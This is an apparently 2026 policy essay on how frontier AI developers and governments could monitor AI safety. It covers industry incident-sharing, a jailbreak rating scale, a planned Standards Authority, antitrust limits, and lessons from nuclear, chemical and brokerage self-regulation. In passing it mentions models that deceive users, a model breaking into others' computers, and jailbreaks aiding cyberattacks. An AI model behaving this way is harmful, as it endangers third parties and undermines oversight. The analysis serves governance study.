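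The Forum wants to keep the first two apart. It argues that companies would share less if telling a competitor about a flaw could trigger a duty to tell a regulator. It also argues that near misses and other early warnings usually fit better in voluntary channels, because regulators who received every anomaly would struggle to find the serious ones.

These are reasonable concerns, but the Forum's members have an interest in the answer. Under this arrangement, six competitors could all know about a worrying near miss that no government had heard of. A law could instead address the Forum's concern by promising companies lighter penalties for problems they report early.

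OpenAI's 2026 incident shows how voluntary sharing could help and where it would fail. OpenAI's staff saw the first signs of trouble about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and a prompt warning might have led Anthropic to search its own records much sooner. But a company can only warn others about a problem it has recognised, and OpenAI hadn't grasped what the signs meant.

A monitor with the power to inspect might have recognised it. The agreement, as the Forum describes it, does not let the Forum search a member company's computers, question its staff, or publicly name or fine a careless one. The Forum sees what its members choose to send. It meets the accountability half of Ostrom's principle but hardly does the active auditing that the other half requires.

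The Frontier Model Forum does publish standards that could make it easier for others to monitor developers. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* proposes a common scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The rating combines how much extra capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, the range of tasks it covers, and how easy it is to use and to discover. Without a common scale, a company can call a flaw minor that its competitor would call severe, so a rule about fixing severe flaws quickly would mean little. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

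### Guarding against copiers

In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors in order to detect adversarial distillation. In adversarial distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers without permission. The developer gets some of the stronger model's abilities much more cheaply than by building them from scratch.

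Meserole told the House committee that this also endangers the public, because the copy has the original's abilities but not its safeguards. Hostile governments could use the copy for cyberattacks, and so could anyone else if its developer releases it openly.

That argument is convincing for a dangerous model that anybody can download. It is weaker when a competitor sells access to the copy and adds its own safeguards, since this mainly hurts the company whose work it copied. The members would share the same list of suspicious accounts in both cases, so nobody can tell from the sharing which harm they care about more.

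The arrangement resembles the forest patrols in Peru, which mostly protected the forest from outsiders. Forest users have a reason to cooperate against outsiders who take what the users regard as theirs. Each company in the Forum gains directly when it stops a copier, so in the inspection game the reward for a catch is high. The Forum would face a harder test if a member's own model broke into a stranger's computer, because the member would have to tell the others promptly and could expect mostly embarrassment in return.

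### The plan for a Standards Authority

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body with more power. Under federal oversight, independent technical experts would review the most powerful models before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that most of the money should probably come from industry, because the body would need highly skilled staff and a lot of computing power.

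Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for US brokerage firms, inspects them and punishes offenders. The industry funds FINRA, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives it its authority and supervises it. Most brokerage firms that deal with the public must belong to FINRA, and an expelled firm generally can't continue that business.

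Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft quickly praised the idea. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. Developers also had commercial reasons to want a predictable regulator. In June, US export controls had led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had made significant changes to another model at the government's request. Both companies thought the government had gone too far.

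Federal oversight then stalled. The White House drafted an executive order, but it didn't win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan. 李 adds in a Chinese-language account, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the plan. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved.

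The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies began discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination on testing and auditing. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

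Besides setting standards for testing and certifying auditors, the Authority would write rules for reporting safety and security incidents and turn the developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices. Specific practices could be valuable because a promise to "test thoroughly" is much easier to monitor once someone has written down which tests to run and when.

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but 李 reports that some members of the group doubted the Center had enough resources. If the Authority only certified auditors, it would have to rely on their reports, and the developers would still control much of what the auditors saw.

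The companies also had not decided who would run it. They had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). They were also discussing other people, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, but had not yet contacted all of them.

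Experts without ties to the industry are hard to find, and two of the possible scientific advisers have such ties. Beth Barnes heads METR, one of the outside evaluators OpenAI invited to assess its models, so she could be advising a body that certifies her own organisation. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the government's testing centre. Both know the subject very well, and if the Authority excluded everyone with such connections, it might have few people left who could recognise a bad test.

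As of late September, the companies had not explained what the Authority could do to a developer that broke its rules. This is the largest difference from FINRA. A brokerage firm can't resign from FINRA to escape a fine and go on selling shares to the public, but without a law behind the Authority, an AI developer could resign and keep selling its models. As of early December 2026, the target launch date had not passed.

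### Who writes the rules?

The plan would also give three companies considerable influence over their competitors. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, would probably not face evaluation in the first round. The Authority would set capability thresholds, and models that later crossed them could come under its standards. Some people in the industry feared that open-model developers would have little say in standards that might eventually apply to them.

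A standard can favour one way of doing business without naming any company. For example, suppose a rule required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model within a day. A company that runs its models on its own computers could comply, but one that publishes the weights could not, because it can't recall the copies. Competitors that keep their weights private would gain from the rule, but the safety concern behind it would still be genuine.

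Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails, but said the dispute was about who writes them and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Huang objected instead that the predictions of catastrophe were unscientific and irresponsible, which would make a new body unnecessary even if every developer had a vote in it.

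Other critics wanted stronger oversight. Bill Gates said self-regulation was not enough for AI. Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory organisations but argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that they can't replace public oversight. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was more sceptical, and observed that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by creating a new organisation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* takes a middle position, arguing that a regulator modelled on FINRA could work, but that its effectiveness depends on the details of its design.

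### What competition law allows

Competitors who set rules for their industry together also have to consider competition law, which Americans call antitrust law. Its foundation in the United States is the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, including those to fix prices or limit output, without asking whether they also did some good. They judge most other cooperation by its overall effect on competition, a test called the rule of reason.

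Courts usually judge information sharing under the rule of reason. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told each other the latest prices they had charged particular customers. The Supreme Court found this unlawful because, in a market with a few dominant sellers, it tended to keep prices up. But in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Court recognised that exchanging information can make a market more competitive. Judges consider how many competitors there are, and how recent, specific and commercially sensitive the information is.

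Frontier AI has few competitors, so the kind of information they share matters a great deal. A description of a jailbreak reveals nothing about a company's future prices or when it will launch its next model, but its training schedule reveals a good deal about both. A competitor who saw that schedule could relax its own efforts.

An agreement to slow down is much riskier, because it looks like a limit on output, and good intentions may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act doesn't let competitors decide that competition is harmful. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a rather similar argument.

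Cooperation on safety can also lead companies to do less for safety. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution. They had agreed to share their research and, according to the government, not to compete in installing the resulting equipment. The carmakers settled the case. If AI companies agreed to test new models for no more than a month, the agreement would protect each of them from a more careful competitor. A one-month minimum would not, because a cautious company could still test for longer.

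The law on standard-setting is relevant to the open-model developers' fears. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of the National Electrical Code, an influential set of safety rules published by a private association. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court refused to exempt this campaign from antitrust law. A Standards Authority would be safer legally if it based its standards on technical evidence and its founders could not control the process.

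### Amodei's waiver and the consumers' lawsuit

In his 12 September essay calling for slower development, Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and that it would help if the government mediated. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

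On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's renamed AI company. The consumers accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They want a court to stop the alleged agreement and award them three times the damages they can prove.

The complaint relies on press reports and the executives' public statements, and cites no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The consumers treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's reply as evidence that they went ahead anyway. They do not allege that the companies' concerns about safety are fake.

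The consumers still have to prove there was an agreement. Executives who praise the same idea may be making a deal or may simply share an opinion, and antitrust law generally lets competitors ask a government to regulate them. Working together on how to test models is also different from promising to release fewer of them. But even if the case fails, company lawyers may advise against asking for permission, for fear that the request could later be used as evidence of guilt.

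In June, Meserole had made a more modest request than a waiver, asking for clear guidance on what security information companies can share under existing antitrust and export control law. US regulators had withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, which left companies with less guidance. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a precedent for a narrow exemption. It lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, although since September 2025 it has depended on short renewals by Congress. The Act could cover a report about hackers trying to steal a model's weights, but would be much less likely to cover a warning that a model deceives its users.

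Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for a broader exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks without the exemption.

The guidance that Meserole requested could reassure companies that the government won't sue them, but it wouldn't prevent customers from suing. Only Congress could rule out a case like the consumers' lawsuit. An exemption that did so would also remove a protection for the public if the companies used their safety meetings to discuss prices or launch dates.

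### Which kinds of monitoring are risky?

The table applies these rules to steps that developers or an industry body might take. It is a rough guide to US law because the details of an arrangement can change the answer.

| Act | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a rival's public model and publishing the results | Low | The tester acts alone |
| Warning rivals about a jailbreak or an attempted theft | Low | The information is technical and helps everyone defend their models |
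| Setting a minimum standard for testing | Low to moderate | Members can still compete to be safer, but the standard may exclude some rivals |
| Sharing details of suspected copiers | Moderate | Each company can block an account on its own, but an agreement to block it resembles a boycott |
| Inspecting a rival's unreleased model | Moderate to high | The inspector may learn about future products and launch dates |
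| Exchanging training schedules or plans for computing power | High | Each company learns how hard the others intend to compete |
| Jointly refusing to supply a developer that breaks the rules | High | Competitors are acting together to exclude another company |
| Agreeing to delay releases or slow development | Very high | The agreement limits output |

The risk is lowest for what the Forum already does. It rises when a monitor inspects unreleased models or punishes offenders, which are two of the things an effective monitor would most need to do. Developers can reduce the risk from inspections by hiring an independent inspector who sees the unreleased model but tells the other companies only whether it passed.

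Punishment is harder to defend under competition law without government oversight. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their telephone connections to a Texas securities dealer and refused to tell the dealer why. The Supreme Court held that the exchange's duty to police its members did not excuse this. Yet in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court let the exchange fix its members' commissions, which would normally be a flagrant violation, because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise those rates. A Standards Authority without government oversight would lack FINRA's power to shut out an offender, and if its members tried to shut one out themselves, they could not claim that a public regulator was supervising them.

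## How well have other industries policed themselves?

US nuclear utilities, chemical manufacturers and stockbrokers have all tried to police themselves. Unlike the studies of forests and irrigation systems, these cases involve large companies with secrets to keep. The three industries gave their monitors different powers, so their records offer some evidence about which powers an AI standards body would need.

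### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. Joseph Rees recounts in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the accident made utilities realise a failure at one plant could harm them all. That December they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees quotes its founding chairman: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

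In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a model for the oil industry and described how INPO's inspections worked. About 20 people inspected each plant every two years. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection alone. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took another week or two to write and review their report. They also watched the operators handle simulated emergencies.

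INPO gave each plant a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every plant's grade. About 40 percent of plants got a 1 and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, though no plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s. At dinner that evening, INPO congratulated the plants with a 1 in front of everyone and said nothing about the others.

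Low grades also raised a utility's insurance premiums. The utilities jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants, and it can see INPO's grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that its oversight was equally good, and would probably lose its coverage. This arrangement avoids much of the second-order free riding, because no chief executive has to punish a colleague personally. Utilities also don't have to volunteer to pay for inspections, since they all pay dues based on how many plants and reactors they own.

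GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) noted that INPO had no legal authority over the utilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), however, could close a plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and sterner letters, and its concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant down. The owner then proposed a recovery plan, which an INPO panel condemned, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The National Commission thought this case established INPO's authority in the industry. But more than two years passed between the first reports and the shutdown, so the case also shows how slowly peer pressure can work.

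INPO still has much the same structure. According to its own account in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), it has 22 members, a board made up mainly of their chief executives, and a budget of about $110 million. It uses a form of graduated sanctions, in which it first raises problems with a utility's chief executive, then with the board, and can finally suspend the utility's membership. If INPO learns that a utility has broken federal rules, it must make sure that somebody tells the NRC. It keeps its reports on individual plants from the public, arguing that staff would speak less frankly if outsiders could read them.

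Emergency shutdowns have become much rarer since the 1980s, and by 2011 the industry had cut its rate of radiation accidents to about a sixth of its 1980s level. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the NRC was inspecting the same plants and operators were gaining experience. Every US nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, has criticised some of INPO's inspections as too lenient and questioned whether it can be impartial when the industry funds it. The group has also argued that the NRC should not replace its engineering inspections with the plants' self-assessments.

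### Responsible Care

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. US chemical manufacturers adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, after the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry had fallen by about half in ten years. Every member of the main trade association had to join. The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets for reducing pollution and graded its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so.

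King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this was enough. They used the reports on toxic chemical releases that federal law requires factories to file, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that amount.

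Companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were more likely to be members. Between 1990 and 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members, by about a tenth of a standard deviation a year. After the programme began, the yearly rate at which companies cut emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and regulators to companies outside it.

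The evidence that membership made companies worse is weak. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The researchers were more confident that joining had not made companies improve faster.

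The programme may have done more to prevent accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to account for companies choosing whether to join. It estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69 percent. A different method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave an estimate of only 0.66 per 100 plants. An explosion is expensive for the company that causes it and obvious to its neighbours, so companies may have had more reason to apply the codes on accidents than those on routine pollution.

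The industry then added outside checks. By 2002, it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and introduced a security programme that required outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, all members needed third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

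These results are discouraging for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would certify auditors. One possible explanation is that a certifier can confirm a company has a management system without finding out whether it reduces pollution. An AI auditor could similarly confirm that a developer has a procedure for approving releases, even if the developer approves every release.

Responsible Care seems to have helped the chemical industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), found that an accident at one chemical company harmed other companies more after Bhopal, and less once Responsible Care existed. Fishermen have to protect the fish to protect their livelihood, but a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing what people think of them. King and Lenox considered this a possible reason why the programme failed to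 reduce pollution. An industry body for AI developers could also be tempted to improve its members' reputation without improving their conduct.

### Stockbrokers and the SEC

FINRA, the model for Demis Hassabis's proposed AI body, has much stronger powers than INPO or the chemical industry's association. A 1938 law allowed associations of stockbrokers to register with the SEC and discipline their members. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) merged with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

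The brokerage firms that fund FINRA also elect some of its board, but members from outside the industry outnumber those from inside it. FINRA can demand a firm's records and can fine, suspend or expel firms and individual brokers. In 2021, it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, the largest fine it had imposed.

The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties. In 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily blocked FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. The court thought a private body probably could not exercise such a power without government supervision. An AI body with a similar power might need a public agency to review its decisions too.

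The brokers' record shows why supervision matters. In the early 1990s, the NASD both ran the NASDAQ stock market and policed its dealers, who quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in most of the leading stocks almost never used odd eighths. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the NASD had failed to police the dealers and had let them influence it too much. The NASD then gave people from outside the industry more say in running it.

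Supervision doesn't guarantee competence, however. In 2009, FINRA's own review found that its staff had missed chances to expose a multibillion-dollar fraud by the financier Allen Stanford, despite several credible warnings. The SEC failed for years to uncover Bernard Madoff's even larger fraud. FINRA's overall effect is hard to measure because membership is practically compulsory, so researchers have few non-members to compare with its members.

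In 2004, the SEC began a voluntary programme that relied on large investment banks to assess their own risks. The banks badly underestimated the danger of a fall in house prices. In 2008, after the failure of Bear Stearns, the SEC's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed".

### Why a self-regulator may be lax

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) gives a reason to expect weak enforcement even from a competent self-regulator. In its model, customers hire brokers who could cheat them. A self-regulatory body acting for the brokers' benefit decides how often to investigate and how to punish cheats.

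Customers can discourage brokers from cheating by paying them a fee they don't want to risk losing. When the self-regulatory body investigates less often, customers have to pay more, so even honest brokers earn more. Competition doesn't bring the fee down, because customers know that a broker who charges too little will be tempted to cheat.

Suppose a broker can steal 100, and loses both the money and the fee if caught. If the body investigates with probability *p* and always detects theft, a broker with fee *f* stays honest when

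*f ≥ (1 − p)(f + 100)*, which means *f ≥ 100(1 − p)/p*.

In this invented example, each investigation costs 20, which the customer pays on top of the fee, and customers will spend at most 110 in total. The body does best for its members by investigating half the time. The fee is then 100 and investigations cost an average of 10, so customers spend all 110.

Now suppose a government could investigate instead, at 40 per investigation. It would be less efficient, but if it investigated every time, nobody could get away with theft and customers would pay only 40. To keep the government from taking over, the self-regulatory body has to offer customers a deal at least as good, which it can do by investigating about 81 percent of the time. The fee then falls to about 24, and the investigations cost about 16. The threat of government investigation saves customers 70, even though the government never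 investigates anyone.

*Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* reports a laboratory experiment that supported the model's predictions. In the example, the threat only works if the government is willing and able to carry it out. If AI developers thought the government would never act, they could let their standards body inspect much less. If the threat were credible, they would have reason to inspect just enough to keep the government from stepping in. That might still be too little, because the people an AI accident could harm are often not customers and can't protect themselves by refusing to do business with the developers.

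Self-regulation can also weaken other kinds of discipline. A later model by DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (2007), showed that a self-regulator's investigations can partly replace the penalty a bad reputation would have imposed, leaving customers worse off. Van Koten adds that self-regulators in theoretical models have an incentive to cover up violations they detect. An AI company's membership in a standards body could similarly reassure customers who would otherwise have scrutinized the company more closely.

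### What AI developers have and lack

| | INPO | Responsible Care before 2005 | FINRA | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of conduct | High; inspectors work on site | Emissions public by law; companies report their own practices | Fairly high; FINRA can demand records | Outsiders can test released models but see little internal work |
| Shared reputation | Very strong | Strong | Moderate | Probably strong after a major accident |
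| Sanctions | Peer pressure, higher premiums, suspension | Expulsion, never used by 2000 | Fines, suspension, expulsion | No agreed penalties |
| Government backing | NRC can close a plant | No regulator enforced the codes | SEC supervises and reviews penalties | Voluntary accord; some use of export controls |
| Outcome | Far fewer emergency shutdowns, but no comparison group | No faster fall in emissions; probably fewer accidents | Serious lapses, but no comparison group | Too early to judge |

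All three industries had some form of shared reputation, so this can't be what sets INPO apart. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, point to three advantages INPO had over Responsible Care. It had fewer companies to deal with, regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC could act as what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They suggest that effective self-regulation may need informed outsiders who can impose penalties. King takes a similar view in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, which adds clear and impartial checks on compliance and a forum for revising the rules.

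There are few frontier developers, which makes it easier for them to police themselves. They can easily afford inspections on INPO's scale, and they employ the experts such inspections need. The attack on Hugging Face was a warning to them, though a much milder one than Three Mile Island.

AI developers lack most of INPO's other advantages. They compete fiercely, so an inspector from a rival could learn something worth a great deal of money. INPO forbids its members to use what they learn for competitive advantage, and utilities have kept sharing safety information even where they now compete to sell electricity. But an AI developer has more to gain from breaking such a rule. AI developers also have no common insurer that can raise their premiums, and they don't need a license from a regulator to operate their models.

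AI has no equivalent of the public emissions reports either, and King and Lenox could not have discovered without them that Responsible Care's members were improving no faster than other companies. If AI developers set up a standards body but don't publish comparable data on incidents and safety tests, the body could fail in the same way without anyone outside the industry finding out.

### Can inspections keep up?

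The oil industry raised another objection to copying INPO, and it applies even more strongly to AI. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few well-known designs. Rex Tillerson, then the head of ExxonMobil, told the National Commission that oil companies kept moving to new locations and introducing new technologies. An inspection every two years makes sense for a reactor that runs for decades, but an AI developer may replace its main model several times in two years.

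INPO has partly adapted to this problem. Since 2014, it has continuously monitored plant data between visits, and it now gives more attention to plants whose performance is slipping. It also judges how people work, such as whether they notice and correct their own mistakes, so its standards don't become useless when the equipment changes. An inspector of AI developers could similarly check whether staff investigate alarms and have the authority to stop a test. Those checks would have been useful at OpenAI in June 2026, whatever model it was testing.

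Rapid change is also a reason to borrow inspectors from the industry, as INPO does, since a government expert who left a laboratory three years ago may not understand its current methods. But new companies can appear faster than a voluntary body can recruit them. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, an interview published by the American Nuclear Society, Place acknowledged that INPO had had little contact with some new reactor companies, many of which make very small reactors.

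The more serious problem may be how long a self-regulator takes to gain authority. INPO was more than eight years old when the Peach Bottom executives lost their jobs. If AI developers launched their standards body in early 2027 and it developed at the same pace, it would reach that point in about 2035.

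## What can government safety institutes see?

The nuclear industry's inspectors could rely on a government agency with the power to close a plant. Three government bodies might play a similar role for AI: the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the European Union's AI Office. Only the AI Office can legally demand access to a model, and its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

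### Three bodies and their means

The UK government set up its institute in November 2023. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and with attracting strong technical staff despite paying less than private companies. But it can't compel a company to share a model, and they warn that its early access has been under threat.

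The US Center belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and recently changed its name for the second time, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the Center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget. A high-assurance audit of one developer could cost several million dollars a year, so the Center's whole budget might pay for two or three.

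The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the 2024 AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many worked on other tasks, such as promoting the use of AI.

| | UK institute | US Center | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Developers' consent | Developers' consent | Law |
| Power over a dangerous model | Can advise the developer and ministers | Can advise the developer and other agencies | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it from the EU market |
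| Power to fine | None | None | Through the Commission |
| Answers to | Ministers, who answer to Parliament | The Commerce Department and, informally, the White House | The Commission, which answers to the European Parliament |

### How two governments tested o1

The joint UK and US test of OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 is an unusually well-documented example of testing with the developer's consent. That August, OpenAI had agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before and after their release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives the length of access only as "a limited period".

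The two institutes ran separate tests of hacking, biology and software development. They gave o1 questions and computer tasks, and experts also probed it by hand. They compared o1 with an earlier preview of it, OpenAI's GPT-4o and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying, helped with the American hacking tests, and health and homeland security officials helped with the biology tests.

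The version the institutes received had trouble using software tools and formatting its output. The testers adjusted their instructions and added ways for the model to recover from errors, but a version that handled tools better might have scored higher.

| Test | Institute | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level hacking challenges | UK | 36% | 46% |
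| Improving machine-learning models | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 57% | 58% |

In the American hacking test, o1 solved 18 challenges, four more than the best comparison model, including three in cryptography that no other model had solved. In the British hacking test, it did worse than the best comparison model. Both tests had few tasks, and the institutes cautioned that minor differences might be within the margin of error. A minister who saw only one test could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether o1 was a better hacker.

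The institutes gave OpenAI their findings before it released o1 on 5 December, and published a summary and a technical report on 18 December. The UK institute withheld its biology results. That may have been sensible, since detailed results could help someone choose a model for making a weapon, but it meant outsiders couldn't check that part of the work. The institutes concluded that o1's abilities were mostly similar to those of the comparison models. They did not say whether OpenAI should release o1, and had no power to stop the release.

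### The American process in 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a more formal process for models that are good at hacking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the process. National security agencies build a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the NSA helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks the developer of any model that meets the standard for up to 30 days of access before the developer first releases it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

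The review process is voluntary, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that it gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. A developer could therefore submit a model for review, be told a month later that it was dangerous, and release it anyway.

The public can see much less of this process than it could of the o1 test. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration still declined to produce key documents. In June, the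 administration reportedly told the Center to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026).

Some secrecy is necessary to keep the questions from developers and the results from attackers, but the rules of the process are secret as well as the scores. The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments. These centres already do classified work, and their contracts limit what they can do for others, so they don't depend on money from developers. The extra check would take up part of a short 30-day window.

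The UK has continued to publish some results. In September 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament about tests that the institute had published in May. They showed that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were improving faster still (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). That rate is slightly more than a fivefold increase in a year. A government can plan for a trend like this, whereas a single test mostly measures a model that will soon be replaced.

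### What developers have to hand over

The EU has the strongest powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents from a developer, and can evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating systemic risks. It can ask for access through an interface or for the source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the European market, and can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover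 or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

In the United States, the main duties come from state law. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They also have to send the state's disaster agency regular summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. New York's RAISE Act imposes no reporting duties until it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

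| Law | What developers must report | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
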